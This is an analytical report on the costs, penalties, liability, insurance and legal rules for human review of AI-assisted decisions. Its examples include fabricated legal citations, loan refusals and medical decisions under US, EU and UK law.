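For a court filing, suppose a lawyer's check costs $600, 5% of drafts contain a serious error, and each error costs the client $60,000. The check then pays for itself if the lawyer catches just 20% of the errors. Lawyers may also know things that are not in the file, such as which risks the client is willing to take. The other side has a strong reason to expose an invented citation, but less reason to point out a missing precedent that would help the client. The case for review is therefore strongest for court filings when the client can afford it. For someone like Joe, a filing that no lawyer has checked may be better than none.

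Suppose it costs $30 to review a loan refusal, 5% of refusals are wrong, and each wrong refusal does $1,000 of harm. Reviewers would have to catch 60% of the wrong refusals to justify the cost, and the bank would struggle to find out whether they did. A loan officer who sees the same file as the AI has little to add, and unfair treatment of a whole group may not be visible in any single file. But refused applicants know they were turned down and may be able to show that the bank's information is wrong. The bank would probably do better to spend the money on easy appeals, audits for patterns across applicants, and approving a few applicants at random.

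## Penalties, liability and insurance for unchecked errors

An organisation that bears only part of the harm from its mistakes has too little reason to look for them. Courts can make it bear more through fines and damages, and insurers can do so through premiums. Penalties for invented citations in court filings are a useful test of these incentives, because a lawyer can check whether a case exists in minutes, yet many still don't.

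### Invented citations

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York federal court decided in June 2023. Lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury had used ChatGPT for research, partly because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, records at least six non-existent decisions in their brief. When challenged, the lawyers stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total.

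The largest American penalty for a lawyer in the database, as of October 2026, came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. According to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, three briefs cited 15 non-existent cases and attributed invented quotations to eight real authorities. The court charged $500 per fake case and $1,000 per fake quotation, or $15,500. It later added $94,704 for the other side's legal fees, for a total of $110,204 across two lawyers. It also permanently dismissed their clients' claims.

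Large firms make the same mistake. Sullivan & Cromwell apologised in April 2026 for fabricated citations in an emergency motion. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites filings by prominent firms that month as evidence that even sophisticated users have not solved the problem.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026 and counted the US decisions that involved a lawyer.

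| Year | US decisions involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

People representing themselves accounted for another 885 US decisions. The worldwide total had reached 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). But the quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

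The database covers only mistakes that someone discovered and a court wrote about, so neither the rise nor the recent fall shows how often lawyers file invented citations. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 2% contain an invented citation, and courts write about a tenth of those. The database gains 20 cases. Suppose that the next year lawyers file 100,000 such briefs, 1% contain an invented citation, and courts write about a fifth of those. The database then gains 200 cases, ten times as many, even though the share of briefs with an invented citation has halved.

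Use of AI has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Opponents and judges have probably also become more alert. To calculate an error rate, researchers would need a sample of all filings, including those nobody challenged. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of this kind for science, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The audit found that non-existent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025.

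The recent fall in court cases may reflect better models, as Charlotin believes, or a shift to mistakes that are harder to notice. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a tracker in which 933 of 2,203 matters involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. An opponent can't find that mistake by checking whether the case exists. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, found no steady improvement across eight generations of free ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 still hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. The evidence about models is a little old, though, and newer ones may well do better.

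Most of the lawyers caught submitting court filings with AI errors work in small firms. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Pfefferkorn, covers 114 US cases from June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% had between two and 25 lawyers. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. About half of the 34 cases that identified a tool involved ChatGPT.

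Small firms make up much of the American legal profession, so these figures do not prove that they make the mistake more often. A higher rate would not be surprising, though, because a solo lawyer has no colleague to read a draft and may not subscribe to a full legal database.

### When a penalty makes checking worthwhile

Suppose a draft brief has a chance e of containing an invented citation, and an invented citation in a filed brief has a chance q of coming to light. If discovery costs the lawyer F in fines, fees and lost business, filing without a check costs an average of e × q × F. A check that catches every invented citation costs c and removes that expected loss. It is therefore worthwhile for the lawyer when:

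e × q × F > c

If the check catches only a share d of invented citations, the left-hand side becomes d × e × q × F.

For example, suppose looking up every citation in a brief costs $100 in paralegal time, 2% of drafts contain an invented citation, and half of those are discovered after filing. One unchecked brief in 100 then leads to a penalty, so checking saves money only if the penalty exceeds $10,000. The table shows how that threshold changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

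| Situation | Penalty needed to make checking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Original example | $10,000 |
| 80% of invented citations come to light | $6,250 |
| A better AI puts one in only 0.5% of drafts | $40,000 |
| An automatic check costs $5 | $500 |

Actual penalties are often lower than $10,000. Vaquill found that 158 of the 587 US decisions involving a lawyer (27%) recorded a payment of more than $1, and the median payment was $3,000. In the original example, the threat of a $3,000 payment is worth $30 per brief. The threat of a payment as large as the one in *Couvrette* would be worth about $1,100, but a lawyer has little reason to expect one. Many of the cases Charlotin lists for January 2026 ended in a warning.

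Langham (2026) writes in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* that judges have lost patience with unverified citations, but the article's figures do not clearly show this. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 US cases in 2025 (19%) and in 58 of 668 in roughly the first seven months of 2026 (9%). These figures include cases involving litigants without lawyers, and some of the 2026 cases may still end in a fine.

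For many lawyers, a fine matters less than damage to their reputation or licence. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, after one repeatedly denied using AI. In November, Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reported that Ohio's supreme court had indefinitely suspended a lawyer who was dishonest about four invented cases and committed other violations. If a lawyer values their reputation and licence at well over $10,000, the check in the example is already worthwhile.

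Many lawyers who skip the check have probably not made this calculation. Pfefferkorn found that in many cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results. A lawyer who thinks the chance of an invented citation is zero will not check, no matter how large the penalty is. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, note that filings with invented citations kept increasing despite predictions that sanctions would deter them. The number of AI-assisted filings was growing too, so this increase doesn't show that sanctions are useless.

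Courts tend to give lighter penalties to lawyers who admit a mistake. One appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility. This encourages lawyers to correct their mistakes quickly, which limits the harm. But it also lowers the expected penalty for lawyers who don't check their work and are prepared to apologise.

Making the offender pay the other side's fees raises both the penalty and the chance of discovery, because it gives opponents a reason to look for errors. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their fake citations. Such awards deter only if the winner can collect them. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge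 had to order a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 after the lawyer gave the attorneys who had exposed him the "runaround".

Making AI's legal work cheaper to check may prevent more errors than raising fines. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, builds free tools that check this work against real court records. Liu and colleagues tested an AI agent built on GPT-5 that could search legal databases and the web. It caught every non-existent case they planted, 97.1% of citations that paired a case name with another case's reference, and 84% of misrepresented holdings. It caught only 18.2% of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

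Automatic checks are less reliable for determining whether a real case supports a lawyer's argument. Demir gave models passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings the cited case stood for. When Demir removed the right holding, six ordinary language models picked a wrong one 38–86% of the time instead of answering "none of these". The most cautious of four specialised models did so 30% of the time, but it also answered "none of these" for 26% of the questions that had a right answer, so a lawyer using it would have to recheck many sound citations.

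### Who pays when a decision does harm

Most wrong expert decisions never come before a judge who can impose an immediate penalty. The person harmed has to seek compensation from the professional who approved the decision, the organisation that used the AI, or the company that developed it.

A professional is generally liable for malpractice if their work fell below the standard of a competent colleague and caused a loss. Blaming the AI is unlikely to help a lawyer who signed the document. In one Mississippi case, according to Vaquill, a court fined two local lawyers $1,000 each and disqualified them for not reviewing filings that other lawyers had drafted with AI.

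An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it can be negligent itself if it uses a system without testing it. Holding the organisation liable makes sense because it sets the workload and decides whether to pay for checks. American courts have been inconsistent about sanctioning organisations. In a California case, two firms had to pay $31,100 for a faulty brief and no individual lawyer was penalised, while an Alabama court disqualified three lawyers but did not sanction their firm.

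The developer is often best placed to fix a mistake that affects every user, but its contracts may protect it from liability. Amir and colleagues found that many providers of AI legal services include broad liability waivers in their terms and describe their products as "legal information" or "self-help". People who never accepted those terms may still try to sue. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that an insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that it practised law without authorisation and that its tool persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability dispute she had already settled.

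Liability is hard to prove when no one can observe what would have happened without the error. If a lender wrongly refuses a borrower, for example, no one learns whether the borrower would have repaid. A client whose lawyer missed a precedent generally has to prove that they would otherwise have won, which means arguing the original case again as part of the new one. A patient whose kidneys failed may have to show that a blood test would have changed their treatment in time to prevent the failure.

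These difficulties reduce the average cost of an error to the organisation. In the base example, an error does $3,000 of harm. If a quarter of the people harmed notice, half of those make a claim, and half of the claims succeed, one error in 16 leads to compensation, and the organisation pays an average of $188 per error. Damages would have to be 16 times the harm, or $48,000, to make the organisation take full account of it, but courts normally award only the loss itself.

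A regulator's fine could make up some of the difference. In the same example, reviewing every decision costs the organisation a net $11 per decision and prevents 12 errors per 1,000. The organisation would choose review if each error cost it about $917 more on average. If only a quarter of errors were discovered, the fine for each discovered error would have to be about $3,700.

Even a large award has little effect on a firm that cannot pay it. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets gives legal advice to 100,000 people. There is a 10% chance that its AI has a flaw that would cost 2,000 of them $3,000 each, or $6 million in total. Testing that would find and remove the flaw costs $400,000. The testing is worth $600,000 to society (10% of $6 million) but only $200,000 to the firm, which can lose no more than its $2 million, so the firm has no financial reason to test. Amir and colleagues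 consider this problem acute in AI legal services because small companies can serve thousands of users at low cost.

The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to make liability claims involving AI easier to prove by adapting court procedure to the difficulty of getting evidence about AI systems. The European Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports no successor.

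EU member states must write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of negligence, and provides for disclosure of evidence. Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the damage, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can then try to rebut that presumption.

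The directive should help injured patients more than borrowers or legal clients, because it does not cover purely financial loss. Its presumptions help claimants more when the technology is opaque than when outcomes are missing. A patient who cannot explain how an AI works may benefit from them, but still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

### Insurance that rewards checking

Insurance can give a small firm the means to pay for a large loss and a reason to prevent it. If the start-up bought cover for the full $6 million, the insurer would have to charge at least $600,000 for the 10% risk. If the insurer waived that charge for firms that tested their systems, the start-up would spend $400,000 on testing to save $600,000.

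The start-up probably wouldn't buy this cover unless the law or its customers required it, because it would be paying $600,000 to avoid an expected loss of $200,000. If the insurer charged the same premium whether or not the firm tested its AI, insurance would also remove what little incentive the firm had to test.

Insurers also depend on errors being discovered. In the base example, an insurer that paid for every error would pay out an average of $60 per unreviewed decision and $24 per reviewed one, so it could offer a discount of up to $36 for review, which costs $20. But if only a quarter of errors led to claims, review would save the insurer $9 per decision, and the organisation would again do better to skip review. The insurer could require random audits or planted errors as a condition of cover. These would work for citations and many prescription renewals, but would help much less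 with loan refusals.

Insurance exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026, and policies that contain one do not cover the losses it describes. Bauer models providers under these exclusions as having only their own capital to pay claims. When a firm has few assets, this leaves more damages unpaid.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious. An insurer can usually cover the unrelated mistakes of 1,000 clinics out of their premiums, since few clinics will make a costly mistake in the same month. But if all 1,000 use the same AI to renew prescriptions, a single flaw could lead to claims from every clinic at once.

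The alternative to an exclusion is a policy that expressly covers AI errors. Such a policy could pay when a customer proves a loss, though the usual problems of proof would remain. It could instead pay when the system's measured accuracy falls below an agreed level. Claims would then be quicker to settle, but the policy would pay nothing for a disastrous mistake by a system whose average accuracy stayed above that level.

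Amir and colleagues propose insurance for AI legal services as an alternative to a lawyer's review. Users would receive compensation through a set procedure without having to sue. Providers with better results would pay lower premiums and deductibles (the part of each loss that the provider pays itself), and insurers would continuously monitor performance against agreed risk limits. Governments could make the insurance compulsory or leave it to the market.

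The proposal looks attractive for small claims, such as Joe's claim for a refund of his $50 airline ticket. If AI advice carried a 0.5% risk of a $1,000 loss, insuring him against that loss would cost at least $5, compared with $30 for a lawyer to check the advice. At $5, insurance would reduce his average gain from suing from $25 to $20, but he would no longer risk losing $1,000.

The proposal is less convincing when money is a poor substitute for what the user lost, such as custody of a child. It also can't compensate people who never discover that the advice was wrong. The proposal might not cover a court's penalty for an invented citation, because some legal systems do not allow insurance against fines.

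### Pledges as evidence of preserved skill

A client may want to know whether a firm still has people who could do the work if its AI failed. It is hard to tell from the firm's output, because AI can make it look expert either way. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, has developed a theory in which a firm could prove it has such people by promising to pay the client a fixed sum if the work failed. A firm whose staff could rescue many failed jobs would rarely have to pay, so it could afford to promise more than a firm without such staff.

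In Bauer's model, the promised sum must be at least v ÷ θ to compensate the client fully on average, where v is the value of the work and θ is the chance that the client can prove a failure when one occurs. For work worth $10,000 and a θ of 60%, that is about $16,700. If the client checks the work with the same AI model that produced it, the check may miss the same errors. If this reduced θ by 30%, to 42%, the sum would have to be about $23,800. The firm must also be able to afford the promised sum, and a court must be willing to enforce the promise.

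Under Bauer's assumptions, the signal fails where courts enforce only the actual loss, because that loss, $10,000, is too little unless every failure can be proved. Bauer puts the United States in this group. English courts can enforce a larger sum if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the client. Bauer suggests that preserving human skill could count as such an interest, but in the model courts recognise it only if firms' promises already distinguish skilled firms from others. The promises work only if people expect courts to enforce them, so the market can settle into either using large promises or not using them. A deep, long withdrawal of insurance could end their use, and restoring the cover would not bring them back.

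Nobody has tested this theory on a real market. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised preserved professional skill as a legitimate interest. He took the model's numbers from legal sources and earlier modelling instead of estimating them from data. A computer has checked part of the mathematics, but that does not test the assumptions. A promise of a large payment might show only that a firm has a very good AI or accepts only easy work, because either would make payments rare. Such a promise is also impractical when the correct answer is hidden. If a client could prove only 5% of failures, the firm would have to promise 20 times the value of the work.

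Even a promise that worked would not maintain anyone's skill. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, finds that as AI failures become rarer, people must do a larger share of the work themselves to maintain their skill. The firm would therefore still have to pay for that practice.

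## What the law requires of a human reviewer

An oversight requirement is a legal or professional rule that a person must review an automated decision, be able to override it, or answer for it. Such a rule limits how an organisation can prevent mistakes, whereas fines, damages and insurance premiums leave that choice to the organisation. Oversight requirements vary greatly in how much the person has to do. At a Californian health insurer, only a clinician can decide to refuse to cover treatment, while an American bank can let a model refuse a loan on its own as long as the bank tells the applicant why.

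### A person who decides

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. The insurer is responsible for complying even if a contractor runs the software. It must also review the software's performance periodically and let regulators inspect the software. The ban does not mention approvals, which makes sense because insurers already have a financial reason to look for mistaken ones.

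To comply, an insurer must have a qualified clinician consider the individual case. A doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening the files would break the law, but the insurer's records might look much the same as if the doctor had read every file. The law sets no minimum for the time spent on each case or the share of wrong denials the doctor must catch.

The bill does not protect everyone in California, because federal law generally prevents states from regulating employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, or the coverage decisions of Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare has its own similar rule, which requires a physician or other appropriate professional with relevant expertise to review a denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it.

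Lawyers have had a comparable duty since long before AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the filing's legal arguments are based on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, which states adopt with their own changes, add duties of competence and supervision. Partners must make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers and outside helpers meet professional standards.

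In July 2024, the association applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which is advisory. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer should check depends on the tool and the task, and checking every output is not always necessary. For example, a lawyer who has compared an AI's summaries with a sample of contracts and found them accurate may not need to read every remaining contract. Like other forms of selective automation, this approach risks missing rare mistakes.

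Some judges also want lawyers to certify explicitly that they have met this duty. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked its output against a legal database or printed reports. The federal appeals court for the region proposed a similar rule but dropped it in 2024. A certificate adds little to the duty under Rule 11, but it may warn lawyers who do not realise that AI can invent cases.

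English lawyers have the same basic duty but don't need a certificate. In *Ayinde*, decided in June 2025, the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It also called on heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure they do.

These rules work less well for a missing precedent than for an invented citation. The American model rules require a lawyer to tell the court about a controlling decision against their client that the other side has not cited, but only if the lawyer knows of it. A lawyer who never found the decision has not broken that rule, though the search may have been incompetent.

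### A person who can override

The European Union's AI Act asks for something different. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops a "high-risk" system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
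- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer, such as the bank or hospital that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

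As Bauer points out, Article 14 requires only that a person be able to override the system, not that one be present. A bank could in principle satisfy it with a loan officer who monitors a stream of automatic refusals and occasionally steps in. The article requires people to check each output only for systems that identify individuals remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

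High-risk systems include those that assess an individual's creditworthiness and many that are part of medical devices. AI that helps a judge research or apply the law is also high-risk, but a law firm's drafting tool is not. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the guidelines confirm that a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision. A bank must therefore still follow the rules if an officer signs off each score. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* adds that a system can be high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even if it does not formally make one.

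Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies would rely on were not ready. The duties for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment according to the National Law Review, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. The duties for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

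Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 could therefore keep it for years without complying with Article 14. Existing systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

The same regulation weakened an existing duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to support staff in developing that knowledge. A training course would be good evidence that an organisation had met the new duty, even if the staff learned little from it.

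American law uses a clinician's ability to check the software for another purpose, which is to decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or certain other signals and patterns.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
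3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The developer, not the doctor, has to meet the conditions. In its guidance, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well they have tested it. The software should also show which relevant information is missing for the patient. Software for urgent decisions is likely to fail the fourth condition because the clinician has no time for a review.

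The FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new version, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This spares doctors a list padded with bad options, but a single answer also gives them less reason to think of alternatives.

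The lung-clot and mammography systems analyse images, so they are devices no matter how well they explain their outputs. Software that deals directly with patients cannot use the exemption either, regardless of what a state waiver like Utah's allows. For software that does qualify, the test establishes only that a clinician could check the basis of a recommendation, not that they will or that checking will help. In the dermatology experiment, physicians often gave up a right answer when they thought one of the AI's sources supported its wrong one.

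### A person who can be asked to reconsider

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Decisions that use health data face tighter limits.

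An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person affected obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. No one has to review the decision in advance. To comply, the organisation needs a reviewer who can change the result and a way for people to reach that reviewer. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

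Europe's data-protection authorities say in their guidelines on the article that having an employee approve each output is not enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, which means that the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data.

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected another argument for avoiding these requirements, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-reference agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score predicting whether she would repay. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

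The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22, if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would lack protection because only the lender would have duties under the article, and it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

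Under the ruling, the score's influence on a refusal matters more than who signs it. This test is sensible but hard to apply. If loan officers follow a score in 99% of cases, they could be deferring to it or judging each application for themselves and reaching the same result. A bank would have better evidence if its officers recorded their own judgement before seeing the score, at least for a sample of cases.

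In February 2025 the same court also held, in a case involving the credit-reference company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The explanation makes the right to contest more useful, because an applicant who learns that low income reduced their score can check whether the company has the right income.

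The European Commission has also proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when organisations may automate decisions. The proposal is part of a separate data and privacy package, which was still going through the legislative process in mid-2026, as DLA Piper noted when the AI amendment passed.

Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles that took effect in February 2026. Organisations no longer have to fit one of the three exceptions to automate most significant decisions. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so a British lender is much freer to automate loan refusals than a clinic is to automate prescription renewals.

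The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and tells organisations to consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Approving every output without thinking about it would not count as meaningful involvement. But the definition matters less than it used to, because an organisation with no meaningful reviewer can usually still automate the decision if it offers the safeguards.

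### An organisation that tests its model

American bank regulators concentrate on the model instead of the individual decision. From 2011 their main guidance was a letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced it with joint guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It recommends that a bank validate a model before using it, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should limit the model's use or watch it more closely. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

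The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", in which experts critically examine a model. They need enough expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. These are good qualities in any reviewer, but the experts review the model as a whole and do not have to look at individual loan applications. Comparing the model's predictions with outcomes also leaves out refused applicants.

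The guidance is not enforceable. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a conventional credit score but not a language model that reads the application and recommends a refusal. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that banks have to resolve many of their concerns about AI, particularly agents, on their own. *Model Risk Management* (2026) is the bulletin that accompanied the guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and is one of the three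 agencies. In it, the OCC withdrew its 1997 advice on examining credit-scoring models and announced that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026, when it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The term is the current administration's replacement for "artificial intelligence" and covers ordinary AI systems. The framework advises examiners that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can move money may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

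Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes two kinds of human oversight in the OCC's framework. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. A "human on the loop" actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The bank can choose between them according to the stakes, the volume of decisions and whether it could reverse a mistake. The framework creates no enforceable requirement for either.

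State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have a similar document. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the regulators' umbrella group has published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Since examiners choose what to ask for, a publication like this may influence banks even without the force of law.

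The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not specific enough. The reasons must be the ones that led to the refusal, so a lender that cannot work out why its model rejected an application cannot comply.

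A lender's duty to give applicants a reason for its decision does not require a human reviewer, and a computer can write and send the notice. The duty gives the applicant no right to have the lender reconsider. The notice can still expose mistakes such as a misread income, but an applicant who is told the lender's actual reason does not know whether it was a good one.

### Proving that review works

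None of these rules specifies what share of errors a reviewer has to catch. Organisations mostly show that they comply by producing documents, which are much easier to inspect than a reviewer's judgement.

| Rule | Who must comply | Typical evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | Health insurers | Record of a clinician's decision on the individual case | How many wrong denials the clinician missed |
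| Lawyers' professional duties | Lawyers who sign, and their supervisors | Genuine citations and a reasonable inquiry | Whether the brief omits a precedent |
| FDA's software test | Developers | An explanation of each recommendation's basis | Whether clinicians use it to find errors |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers | Design documents, training records, staff with authority | Whether those staff notice errors |
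| GDPR Article 22 and the UK version | Organisations that make the decision | A way to reach a reviewer who can change it | Whether reviewers correct the wrong decisions |
| US bank guidance | Mainly large banks, without enforceable duties | Validation and monitoring reports | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| US credit notices | Lenders | Specific, accurate reasons, on time | Whether the refusal was right |

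The AI Act comes closest to requiring effective review, so compliance with it is the hardest to prove. Bauer argues that Article 14 requires ability but that a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether the organisation assigned and trained a reviewer. He cites a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had training that on paper would have shown they were aware of the risk, but they still did much worse with partly wrong advice.

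*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to establish whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Alternatively, researchers could watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions that should be overridden.

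Some checklist items are useful and quick for an auditor to check, such as whether a doctor who reviews renewals can see kidney tests, has the power to refuse and has more than a few seconds per case. A reviewer without these is unlikely to catch much, so failing the checklist is informative, though passing it is much less so.

Langer and colleagues worry that tests with real tasks would cost too much, need specialist researchers and have to be repeated after changes of staff or software, and that results from one workplace might not apply to another. These are fair objections to a full scientific study, but a basic test can be fairly cheap if people already review every output. Planting 100 errors in a reviewer's ordinary work adds 100 reviews, which would cost $2,000 at the base example's $20 per review, plus the cost of writing realistic errors. Collecting 100 of the AI's own mistakes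 would cost $300,000, because at an error rate of 2% professionals would have to recheck about 5,000 decisions.

If the law attaches consequences to the test result, the number of planted errors matters. Suppose a regulator required reviewers to catch at least half of them. With 20 errors, a reviewer who catches 40% in the long run would have about a 24% chance of passing, and one who catches 60% would have about a 13% chance of failing. With 100 errors, those chances would fall to about 3% and 2%. The regulator would also have to limit false alarms and stop organisations from planting errors that are easy to spot.

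Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by testing reviewers when the checklist result is not clear enough. But nominal review can clearly pass a checklist, and would then go untested. It would be better to choose which reviewers to test by how much harm their mistakes could do, or by warning signs such as almost never overriding the AI.

Europe has not yet settled how auditors should check compliance with Article 14. Standards bodies were still working on this when Langer and colleagues wrote, and the delay to such standards was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The July 2026 regulation also directs the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. Langer and colleagues warn that without a concrete standard, organisations could present almost any arrangement as compliant, and small firms without a legal department might avoid useful systems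 because they can't tell what the law requires.

Even a good standard could not make every kind of review testable. A bank, for example, cannot test a reviewer by planting a refusal of someone who would have repaid, because it cannot know who would have. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness is even harder to test, because it has several definitions and no system can satisfy them all at once. An auditor would have to choose one before counting the unfair decisions a reviewer missed.

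## How oversight requirements change what organisations adopt

Requiring a person to review every automated decision adds the cost of review to each one. An organisation can pay for proper review, keep the work with its professionals, or look for the cheapest review the regulator will accept.

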